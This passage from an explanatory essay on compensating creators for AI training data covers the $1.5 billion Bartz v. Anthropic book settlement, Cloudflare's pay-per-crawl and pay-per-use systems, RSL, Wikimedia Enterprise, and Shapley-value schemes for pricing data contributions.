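Reddit can reply that its users get a free service in exchange. Jia and colleagues do not reject such exchanges, but they want companies to be open about uses that go beyond the service. Many platforms wrote their terms before anyone was buying posts to train chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has warned companies that quietly changing such terms may count as deception. Google, Meta, Adobe, Snap and X have nevertheless changed their terms.

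### Bought books and pirated books

The largest payment to creators in either survey came out of a lawsuit against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes two ways the company collected books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including at least five million from Library Genesis, which Meta also used, and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying them.

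Anthropic later grew uneasy, for legal reasons, about the pirated books. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who emailed major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. The court thought he might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another technology company soon reached some. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

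The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because it served a new purpose, which he called "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since it merely replaced each paper copy with a more convenient digital one. But he found that keeping pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of them for training. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for its users, so Alsup did not decide how the law would treat that.

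Under this ruling, a company may train on a book once it has lawfully bought a copy, and if the copy is second-hand the author receives nothing. Rightsholders dispute this part of the ruling. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accuses Alsup of glossing over the effect on the market for the works, which it considers the most important test of fair use. In *Kadrey*, another judge of the same court thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. Alsup's ruling on piracy alone exposed Anthropic to very large damages. In July 2025 he allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the downloaded books, with a trial due in December. In August the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

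### What $3,000 a book measures

A company facing trial will settle for roughly what it expects to lose. American copyright law lets courts award statutory damages without proof of actual loss. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* put the range at $200 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful. The usual minimum is $750.

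The settlement covers 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at $750 per work, or $72 billion at $150,000 per work. It would have owed nothing if a jury had found the downloads to be fair use, and far less if an appeals court had decertified the class. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,100 per work. A company would pay that much, for instance, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of an award of $31,000 per work. This calculation does not depend on Claude's abilities or on what any book contributed to them.

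The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for every title, whether it is a celebrated novel or an out-of-date manual. A book qualifies only if its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Registration does not affect how much a model can learn from a book, but an owner who did not register in time cannot claim statutory damages. This requirement, together with the removal of duplicates and books without a standard identifying number, helped reduce seven million copies to fewer than half a million works. Some authors lost their claim because their publisher had failed to register the book. One publisher, Macmillan, offered to compensate its authors in full, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

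Anthropic also stated that no model it had released commercially was trained on any part of either pirate collection. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some of its models on parts of both, so if the statement is accurate, those models were never released commercially. The Associated Press (2026) reported the settlement as payment for using pirated books to train Claude, which contradicts Anthropic's account. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them.

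Alsup's order provides a starting point for calculating a different price. Anthropic's customers wanted Claude to write well, so the company valued books with good prose, careful organisation and accurate facts. He wrote that it could have trained its models without any books, but only by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples and electricity for additional training. That extra cost, which the settlement did not require anyone to estimate, would be a reasonable measure of what books as a class are worth to the company.

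HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title does not confirm the figure in the Anthropic settlement, because the two payments are for different things. HarperCollins sold permission to train, with limits on how much text the model may repeat word for word. The Anthropic settlement releases claims over past copying and does not license any future use.

### How silence binds half a million works

Many owners ended up on one side of this bargain without meeting, because American courts allow class actions. A few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and a judge decides whether the claims are alike enough and which lawyers may represent the group. An administrator then notifies the members, who may opt out and sue separately. Those who do nothing stay in, so a class action, unlike a union, does not have to persuade people to join. The outcome binds everyone who stays in, even those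 who never file for their money.

Few class members opted out of the Anthropic book settlement. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential members, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, fewer than four in every thousand on the list. Owners claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. If one owner opted out, the work was also removed for its other owners, so an author or publisher could exclude the other from the settlement for that work. Anthropic could cancel the agreement if too many members opted out.

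Class members also cannot undercut one another the way A and B could. If a company has pirated two nearly identical archives, it owes damages for both, and settling with B does not remove its debt to A. Statutory damages add up across works, unlike marginal values. Copyright law therefore produced a price of about $3,000 per book, even though removing any one of the books would hardly have affected any model.

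Acting as a single class leaves members with very little control. They did not choose their lawyers and could not instruct them to ask for a say in how Anthropic trains its models. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the strongest objections came from people outside the class, and the court declined to consider them. Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was far too low when statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work. The court replied that the class risked losing everything at trial, and that a verdict of many billions could itself fail on appeal because courts limit enormous awards of statutory damages.

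A class action is also better suited to settling past claims than to arranging future use. Members of the Anthropic class gave up only claims about the company's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and anything the company has done since. In 2011 a court rejected a settlement between authors and Google over its scanning of books, partly because it would have released future claims as well. That settlement offered at most about a tenth as much per book as Anthropic's. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) counts the narrow release as a strength, and it does benefit authors. But because the release is narrow, the Anthropic settlement provides no continuing income and does not create a licence that other AI companies could take up.

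### Dividing the money

The authors' lawyers at first left publishers out of the class. Judge Alsup questioned this because many authors had signed their rights over to a publisher, and the final class includes both authors and publishers. For trade and university press books, the payment is split evenly by default between the author's side and the publisher's, but either side can ask for a different split if the contract supports it. Textbooks have no default split. An author who owns all the rights, such as one who self-published, keeps the whole payment.

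Alsup feared that publishers would use their position to impose a percentage on authors whose contracts entitled them to more. His *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which he wrote days before he stopped hearing cases, is mainly about the lawyers, who had asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million. A quarter of that was for three firms that he had never appointed, some of which had worked with publishers and some with authors. He saw a real danger that the appointed lawyers had promised these firms money for persuading their contacts not to opt out. He did not establish that this had happened, but anyone who negotiates for half a million absent people may be tempted to make such a deal.

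The lawyers later reduced their request to 12.5%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, granted final approval on 20 July 2026 and awarded about 6.8%, or $101.56 million. A tenth of that stays on hold until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed. The lawyers had also requested $50,000 for each of the three authors who brought the case, but she awarded them $15,000 each. Two of the firms left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

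The smaller fee leaves more for the owners, as do the 41,970 unclaimed works, whose share goes to the other owners rather than back to Anthropic. After the lawyers' fees and about $15 million in administration costs, roughly $1.38 billion remains for the 440,490 claimed works, or about $3,140 each. This is slightly more than the $3,000 per work that the notice estimated before costs. If the payment is split evenly, the author receives about $1,570.

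*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors began receiving a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work in the week of 23 November 2026. The Authors Guild puts this at about 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit, which is due by mid-December, 30 days after the company first sold shares to the public. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, works whose owners disagree about the split will be paid in a later round, and a court-appointed official will decide any dispute the owners cannot resolve.

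### Are these just early prices?

A defender of markets can answer that secret terms, lump sums and payments under threat of a lawsuit are typical of a young market, and will fade as standards develop and the law becomes clear. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare data to grain, whose buyers and sellers quarrelled over quality until official grades and futures contracts (promises to deliver a standard grade at a later date) made one lot interchangeable with another. Oil similarly moved from chaotic local trading to world benchmark prices, and railway shares became easy to trade once stock exchanges had set rules for listing and accounts.

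While courts disagree about the law, a publisher that might lose will accept a modest offer, and an AI company that might lose will pay for material it may be entitled to use for free. Both are limiting their legal risk, so the prices they agree on are weak evidence of how much the material adds to a model. Jia and colleagues suspect the same of some of the deals on their list. Still, the deals so far don't show that licensing can never pay creators. HarperCollins's flat price per title, with half for the author, is a simple term that other publishers could copy.

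Settled law might push prices either way, though. If appeals courts follow Alsup, a company will only have to buy a copy of a book to train on it, and the fear of liability that led to the settlement of $3,000 a work will disappear once companies stop pirating. If they side with the *Kadrey* judge, companies will need permission for much more of what they use, and anyone who can withhold an irreplaceable collection will be able to charge a high price for it. In either case, Reddit's volunteers will receive nothing unless Reddit chooses to share its licensing revenue.

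There is also little sign that the market is maturing on its own. None of the 2025 entries in Jia and colleagues' table has a public price, and none shares revenue with creators. The sample for that year is small, and a few prices have since come out, some because stock market rules require companies to report large sources of income. But a price that only the two parties know cannot signal scarcity to other producers, as the price of tin does. A publisher deciding whether to commission another repair manual, for example, has no way of learning that AI companies are short of them.

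Data, unlike grain, is nonrival, so interchangeable archives would still drive each other's prices down even with standards. A reliable grading system would help the owner of C, the unique repair manuals, prove what they are worth, but it would also show buyers which archives they could do without. Institutions had to develop grain's standards, which did not come simply with time. Merchants in Chicago founded an exchange in 1848, and the US Department of Agriculture later set official grades.

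## Charging AI systems for access to websites and to Wikipedia

Most websites are too small to negotiate a licence with an AI company. Since 2025, several firms have built systems that let a site post a price for its pages, which an AI company's software can read and pay without negotiation. Interest in these systems grew as the older exchange, in which search engines read pages for free and sent visitors in return, broke down.

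### What an AI summary does to a website's traffic

Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, an AI-written summary of web pages that usually appears above the links. Publishers blame these summaries for their loss of visitors, but traffic figures alone cannot prove this. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google only launched AI Overviews in 2024, so they cannot explain the whole fall.

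Agarwal and Sen (2026) isolate the effect of AI Overviews in an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the links up to fill the gap. A control group of 396 saw Google's usual pages. The two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered an Overview.

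On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 times when they saw it, a drop of 38%. The share of searches without a click to an outside website rose from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the drop to 39.8%. Most searches had no Overview, so the loss across all searches was smaller, about 15% on the original figures. It will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

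The experiment found no loss to Google when people searched without Overviews. People with and without them searched equally often and clicked on about the same number of advertisements. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches, though a survey at the end of two weeks might miss the benefit of saving a few seconds on each search. People with Overviews who clicked through to websites stayed no longer than those without, although Google has said that Overviews send websites better visitors. Links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

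Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites even less, but they may not be typical.

### Charging the crawler

AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites automatically. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages it wants crawlers to avoid, but a crawler can ignore the file. Cloudflare runs a network that websites use to deliver their pages faster and block attacks. Requests to more than 20% of the web pass through its machines, so it can stop crawlers from reaching those sites. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers on new sites unless the owner chose otherwise. It also launched Pay Per Crawl, a trial system for owners who would rather charge crawlers than block them.

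Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a sale works:

1. The AI company registers its crawler with Cloudflare. The crawler then signs each request with a cryptographic key, so that no other program can pose as it.
2. The site's owner sets a price per page and decides whether to charge each crawler, block it or let it in for free.
3. When the crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns the price with code 402, "Payment Required", a part of the web's technical rules that hardly anyone had used.
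4. The crawler either repeats the request with an agreement to pay and receives the page, or leaves without it. It can also state a maximum price in its first request, and if the owner's price is lower, it pays only the owner's price.
5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the AI company and pays the site.

An owner can also "charge" a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account. In practice this blocks the crawler, but the operator can see that access is for sale.

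The lowest price an owner can set is $0.001 a page (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At that price, News Corp would have to sell 50 billion page fetches a year to match the roughly $50 million a year it gets from OpenAI. Pay Per Crawl was still in closed testing in November 2026, sixteen months after its launch. Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through the system or disclosed its own share of the money.

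Amazon's cloud business offers a similar charge per request, which buyers pay in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar). Cloudflare has a newer product for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists the search company Ceramic.ai and the investors' site Stocktwits among the product's first sellers. They charge agents for data feeds and software tools, which is closer to an ordinary software business than to paying reporters for articles.

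### Paying for use instead of visits

A year after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare was moving away from it. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it.

Charging for each answer can bring in far more than charging for each crawl. Suppose a visit earns a website one cent in advertising. Based on Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites lose about 230 visits, or $2.30, for every 1,000 searches that show an Overview. If all those Overviews draw on a single page that is crawled once and stored, a fee of $0.001 per crawl brings its owner $0.001. The same fee per answer would bring in $1.

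Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered testing in September 2026, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payment. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results. You.com, another AI search company, is testing a system in which agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. Both companies are far smaller than Google or OpenAI. OpenAI has joined Cloudflare in a research pilot, but Digital Content Next's *The Agentic Internet Is Here* (2026) describes the pilot's purpose as making AI search more accurate and up to date, and does not mention payment.

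Charging by use is harder to verify than charging for crawling. A website can check crawling charges against its own visitor records, but only the AI company can see how often its system used a page in an answer. The publisher therefore has to trust the company's count or have the right to audit it.

Google has been paying digital publishers for how much their content contributes to AI answers in search and other products, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) repeats that report's figures, in which one publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another roughly $50,000 to $60,000. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that participants find the payments unpredictable and hard to track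 from month to month. The gap between the two publishers may be fair if one contributed far more than the other, but neither can easily check whether that was the case.

### Terms that software can read

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard for stating licence terms, not a payment service. A site adds a line to its robots.txt file that points to a licence that software can read. The licence can allow free use or require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Unlike Pay Per Crawl, RSL does not depend on any one company's network.

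A sister organisation, the non-profit RSL Collective, wants to negotiate royalties for all its members at once. In *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026), its head of partnerships, John Boyden, says an AI company could make one deal with the collective instead of 100,000 separate ones. Members include Reddit, Yahoo, USA Today and the magazine publisher People Inc. They pay no dues, and the collective plans to keep a percentage of the royalties to cover its costs, as the songwriters' society ASCAP does. The large network companies Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have agreed to use the standard when they check crawlers.

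Boyden calls this a $100 billion opportunity but says most publishers currently receive "effectively zero" from AI companies. Veseling's article lists many members and technical partners but no AI company that has agreed to pay.

The collective's rules make it easy to join but weaken its bargaining position. Members can leave after a month and can still sell the same content on their own. That suits a small publisher with little to lose, but it lets an AI company respond to a high price by approaching members one by one, as the buyer did in the example of the two news archives. Stricter rules might conflict with antitrust law, which limits competitors' ability to set prices together.

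The known payments under these schemes are small or undisclosed.

| Scheme | What triggers a payment | Companies known to pay | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A crawler fetches a page | None named | At least $0.001 a page |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | An AI company reports a use | Ceramic.ai and You.com, in trials | None published |
| RSL Collective | An AI system uses a page in an answer | None named | None published |
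| Google's pilot | Google's own estimate of contribution | Google | From about $50,000 to over $1 million for two publishers |

### Why retrieval is easier to meter than training

These schemes suit retrieval much better than training. In retrieval, a system fetches particular pages to answer a user's question and can record which pages it fetched for each answer. Training leaves no individual uses to count, unlike the placing of songs in Jordan's music market, so a meter can only count the crawler's visits.

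Sellers also have more bargaining power over retrieval than over training, because retrieval requires continuing access. A company that wants to answer questions about today's council meeting needs today's report, and if it refuses to pay, the publisher can withhold the next one. Once a company has trained on an archive, the owner has little left to withhold. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A fee per crawl would earn some money from these requests, but like the lump sums in many licensing deals, it would not rise with the model's profits.

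Even in retrieval, a site can charge much only for information that is hard to find elsewhere. Cloudflare has suggested a marketplace that would pay more for original content that fills a gap in what an AI system knows. In the example of the three sources, such a marketplace would reward the unique repair manuals but neither of the overlapping news archives.

Courtney Radsch, a media researcher, argues against charging only for retrieval in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), because training and retrieval are layers of the same product. A system that summarises a news report can write fluent prose because its makers trained it on publishers' work, often without permission. If publishers charge only for retrieval, they receive nothing for that earlier use. This is a good argument that AI companies owe something for training, but training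 is still hard to meter, so payment for it would need another basis, such as a share of revenue or a fee set by law.

### Who runs the tollbooths

Radsch's article summarises *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report that she and Karina Montoya wrote for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group. They divide the licensing market into three tiers. At the top, well-known publishers sign confidential contracts with large AI companies. In the middle, more than a dozen intermediaries, including Cloudflare, Microsoft and start-ups such as TollBit, detect crawlers, run marketplaces or divide up revenue. At the bottom, local newspapers, minority-language media, specialist outlets and individual writers are almost entirely absent from the market.

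The report also finds that contracts have not protected the top tier's traffic. Publishers with AI deals at first received many more clicks from AI products than publishers without them. This advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, as the click-through rate from AI systems to publishers fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Publishers without deals lost a smaller proportion of their clicks. A publisher that accepted a lower fee in exchange for prominent links would have made a bad deal.

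Radsch worries most about what she calls the publisher double bind. Google and Microsoft run AI products that reduce visits to websites, and they are also building the systems that let websites earn money from AI. As a publisher loses traffic, it needs the new income more and is less able to refuse their terms. Radsch compares this to online advertising, where publishers came to depend on tools from Google, which a court later found to hold an illegal monopoly. Start-ups offer only limited protection, because most rely on venture capital and the same large companies could buy them.

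Google's position also weakens the threat to block crawlers. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and for training, but Google uses one for both search and AI. According to Weiss and colleagues, Google supplies about 88% of websites' referral visits, so few owners can risk blocking it. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) describes Cloudflare's response, a new default that from 15 September 2026 would block such mixed crawlers from pages with advertising. The default applies to new sites and to free users who have not changed their settings, and any owner can switch it off. The Next Web doubts that one company can restore the old exchange, because AI companies may find ways around the block.

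British regulators want Google to let publishers opt out of its AI summaries without losing their place in search results. Agarwal and Sen support giving publishers more control but doubt that it would bring their visitors back. If one site withdraws, Google can still write the summary from other sites, and the summary will still keep people from clicking. The site that withdrew still loses visitors and is no longer cited. Opting out would work better if most sites covering a subject did it together.

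There is nevertheless a good case for intermediaries. A local newspaper cannot identify every disguised crawler or invoice dozens of AI companies, but a network company can do this for millions of sites at once. It can also tell publishers which crawlers visit, how often, and which pages they request, so they no longer have to negotiate without this information. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved programs goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. A signal from the network that a page is unchanged could save AI companies and publishers the expense of these visits. Posted prices may especially help small AI developers. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* warns that licensing costs could keep newcomers out of the market, and a start-up can pay for a thousand pages far more easily than it can negotiate with a thousand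 publishers.

Cloudflare also differs from Google because it does not run a search engine or chatbot that profits from keeping readers away from websites. But nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers, and it would set the commission that both they and the websites pay. Weiss and colleagues, who work at Cloudflare, argue that blocking made content scarce and so helped publishers get better deals. They cite more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but that count starts two years before Cloudflare began blocking by default, so it does not show that blocking led to the deals. They concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income that websites have lost.

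An open standard such as RSL could limit an intermediary's power, because a site could take its terms to Akamai or Fastly if Cloudflare raised its commission. That would help only if AI companies accepted the standard from all three providers, and it would not help people who lose access when sites restrict it. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) links Cloudflare's marketplace to a wider process of "data enclosure", in which material that was open to anyone becomes available only on its controllers' terms.

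### Free text and paid delivery at Wikipedia

Wikipedia cannot charge for its text in this way. Its volunteers publish under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the articles if they give credit and share any adapted text under the same terms. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the encyclopedia, launched a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for a fast feed of new edits in a consistent format, a guaranteed level of service and technical support. Everyone else can still read the site, use its ordinary data connections or download a complete copy for free.

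This separates charging for an article from charging for its delivery, which most of the schemes above combine. An article is nonrival, so charging for it would exclude people whose use takes nothing from anyone else, which was Arrow's objection to prices on information. But the servers that deliver it are rival, because a crawler that requests millions of pages uses capacity that human readers need. A charge for heavy delivery can therefore discourage waste while leaving the knowledge free.

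The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. These programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic. They cost more to serve because they also request obscure pages, which have to come from the foundation's main data centres, while human readers tend to want the same popular articles, which can be kept on servers near them.

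Google was among the first customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, and in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity had also signed up. Several of these large AI companies are missing from the public lists of those paying per crawl. But Wikimedia Enterprise earned only $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, before most of these customers were publicly named, while the foundation as a whole took in about $185 million, mainly from donations.

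Enterprise cannot charge much more than it would cost a customer to download the free copy of Wikipedia and build its own system for keeping it up to date. The price therefore reflects the convenience of the service, not the value of the encyclopedia to an AI model. A company that only wants a copy for training may not need Enterprise at all, but one that answers questions about current events needs the latest edits and has a reason to keep paying.

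### The paradox of reuse

Payments toward Wikipedia's server costs do not make up for lost readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the preceding months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the decline to AI answers in search and to people looking for information on social media. Some readers become editors or donors, so a lasting fall in visits could eventually shrink both groups.

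The paradox of reuse is that the more widely other companies reuse a freely licensed source, the less reason people have to visit it, and the harder it becomes to find the contributors who keep it going. Nicholas Vincent, one of the researchers behind the proposal for collective bargaining over information, applied the idea to language models in December 2022. The subtitle of his later essay, *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, describes what is happening as "quasi-enclosure" and "Subsidized Club Goods that Sort of Look Like Public Goods".

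Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land that villagers had used for grazing. What has happened to Wikipedia is less drastic, since everyone can still read and copy all of it, so "quasi" seems the right qualification. The second description is more precise. Economists call a good public if it is nonrival and nobody can be kept from using it, like a lighthouse. A club good is also nonrival, but its owner can exclude people who do not pay, as a streaming service does. A free chatbot resembles a public good while its owner subsidises it, but the owner can still start charging, add advertising or withdraw it. Users who had stopped visiting the original source would then have to return to it, and by then fewer people might be maintaining it.

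As readers move from Wikipedia to chatbots, their feedback goes to AI companies instead of the commons. Anyone who spots a mistake in a Wikipedia article can correct it for everyone, but a correction given to a chatbot reaches only the company, which can use it to improve its own product without sharing it. The company can also see where knowledge is missing from the questions its chatbot fails to answer, which volunteers could have used to decide what to write next.

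Wikimedia Enterprise does not cause any of this, and closing it would not bring readers back. AI companies could still use the text, and the foundation would have less money to cope with their crawlers. Paying customers collectively have an interest in keeping the encyclopedia healthy, but each also benefits when its rivals pay. To sustain the community as well as the servers, Enterprise contracts would need to secure something besides fees, such as visible credit, links that people follow, and reports of the errors that users find. The foundation has limited power to insist on these terms, because a customer that leaves loses the fast feed but keeps the right to download every article.

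## Paying contributors by how much their data improved the model

The schemes that websites have tried charge AI companies for fetching a page or using it in an answer. A more ambitious idea is to pay people according to how much their material improved the model. Anthropic's leaders discussed this in the summer of 2021, a few months after the company's founding, in an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), the memo recently became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit that authors brought over pirated books.

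The memo's author complained that a few large companies were training AI on the work of scattered people, keeping the profits, and in the long run making those people's labour obsolete. If nothing changed, the author expected AI companies to become less popular but keep taking data, creators to wall off their work, and governments to crack down, probably on AI in general. The author proposed paying data producers a fraction of each model's profits in proportion to their contributions, preferably as an ownership share.

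Anthropic's Dario Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones commented in the margins. Amodei thought such an arrangement might emerge eventually, but "not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and hoped to avoid that by proposing it at the start. According to RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, Jones compared data to farming and forestry, where many suppliers provide an essential input and the structure of the market keeps any single buyer from taking all the value.

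Sources disagree about who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange credited it to Amodei in March 2026, but its later essay describes the author as unknown. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez attribute documents on the subject to both Olah and Amodei. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), which decided what the parties could keep secret, lists no exhibit under the memo's title, but this doesn't cast doubt on the memo because the order covers only documents that someone had asked to seal.

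Paying people "in proportion to what they had contributed" requires a number for each contributor, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

### Two ways to measure a contribution

Let N be the set of all n sources, and let v(S) be the value of a model trained only on the sources in some set S. The simplest measure of source i's contribution is its leave-one-out value, which is another name for its marginal value:

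v(N) − v(N without i)

The main alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine adding the sources to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each one raises the model's value when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of sources that excludes i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the sources in S arrive before i, and the second is how much i adds when it joins them.

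The example of the two near-duplicate news archives, A and B, and the unique repair manuals, C, has only six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under leave-one-out, A and B get nothing and C gets 30, so the company keeps 60 of the model's value of 90. Under the Shapley value, each contributor gets 30, which distributes all 90. Shapley payments always add up to the total value, and identical contributions always earn the same amount. In practice, a company would use these proportions to divide whatever part of its profits it had agreed to share.

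The Shapley value therefore gives A and B credit for the 60 that the model would lose without both of them. But it also rewards copying. If B's owner enters the same archive again under another name, three near-duplicates share the 60 and each receives 20. B's owner now collects 40 and A's share falls from 30 to 20, although the model is no better. Under leave-one-out, the extra copy earns nothing. On the open web, where anyone can republish an article or have a chatbot paraphrase it, a Shapley scheme would need a reliable way to find the original.

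### The cost of measuring

Calculating exact Shapley values directly means training a model on every combination of sources. Three sources require seven models, and 30 require more than a billion. For the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, the number of models would have more than 145,000 digits. Leave-one-out requires only one extra model per source, but even that is infeasible when a single training run can cost many millions of dollars.

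Researchers have several methods that need less computation, but each has a drawback. One is to try a random sample of orders instead of all of them. This works well for a few large sources but badly for many small ones. Suppose a thousand near-duplicate archives share the 60, so that each has a Shapley value of 0.06. In any order, an archive adds 60 if it arrives first and nothing otherwise. Estimating its value to within about a tenth would take roughly 100,000 random orders.

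Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the finished model would have differed if one item had counted slightly less in training. But if the training data contains another copy of the item, the estimated change is close to zero, so A and B are again valued at almost nothing.

A third method is to train many small models and assume that their results carry over to a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes RegMix, which relies on this assumption. RegMix needs only the ranking of different combinations of data to stay the same as models grow, which is enough for choosing training data. Setting payments also requires the size of the gap between sources, which can double while their ranking stays the same.

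Grouping similar sources also saves work. A company might measure ten kinds of text, which would take 1,023 small models, instead of measuring half a million books individually. It would have a value for fiction but still no way to divide that value among novelists.

All of these methods also require somebody to decide what v measures. *Cloze Encounters* estimated how much Books3, a collection of pirated books, improved language models, using a test that earlier work had used to find out which books a model had memorised. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects that a test of memorisation cannot simply be reused as a measure of performance. This is a serious problem for payment, because under such a test a book that many websites quote would earn more than an obscure one that taught the model something useful.

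### From a valuation to a price

Even a perfect valuation measures only what data is worth to the buyer. People's willingness to supply it also depends on what they give up by doing so, which usually only they know. Paying them by contribution can give them a reason to misstate what they give up.

Suppose C's owner has to spend 10 on preparing the repair manuals, which are worth 30 to the company. The deal creates a gain of 20, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between buyer and seller, so the company pays 20, which covers the owner's costs and leaves a profit of 10. If the owner falsely claims that the work costs 20, the gain appears to be only 10. The company then pays 25, and the owner's profit rises to 15.

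Leave-one-out can encourage the opposite lie. Say A costs 5 to supply and B costs 25, and the company buys only the archive whose owner reports the lower cost. Whichever it buys has a leave-one-out value of 60, because the training data contains no other news archive. Both owners will therefore claim to have almost no costs, and the company may end up buying the archive that costs more to supply.

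In auction theory, a company can get sellers to report their costs honestly by paying each chosen seller the highest cost that seller could have claimed and still been chosen. A would then receive 25, because the company would have bought from B at any higher figure. Claiming a cost of 10 instead of 5 would not change A's payment, and claiming 30 would lose the sale. C would receive 30. But if B could supply its archive for 6, A would receive only 6. This rule selects the cheapest supplier, but it also brings back the competition between substitutes that the Shapley value was supposed to correct.

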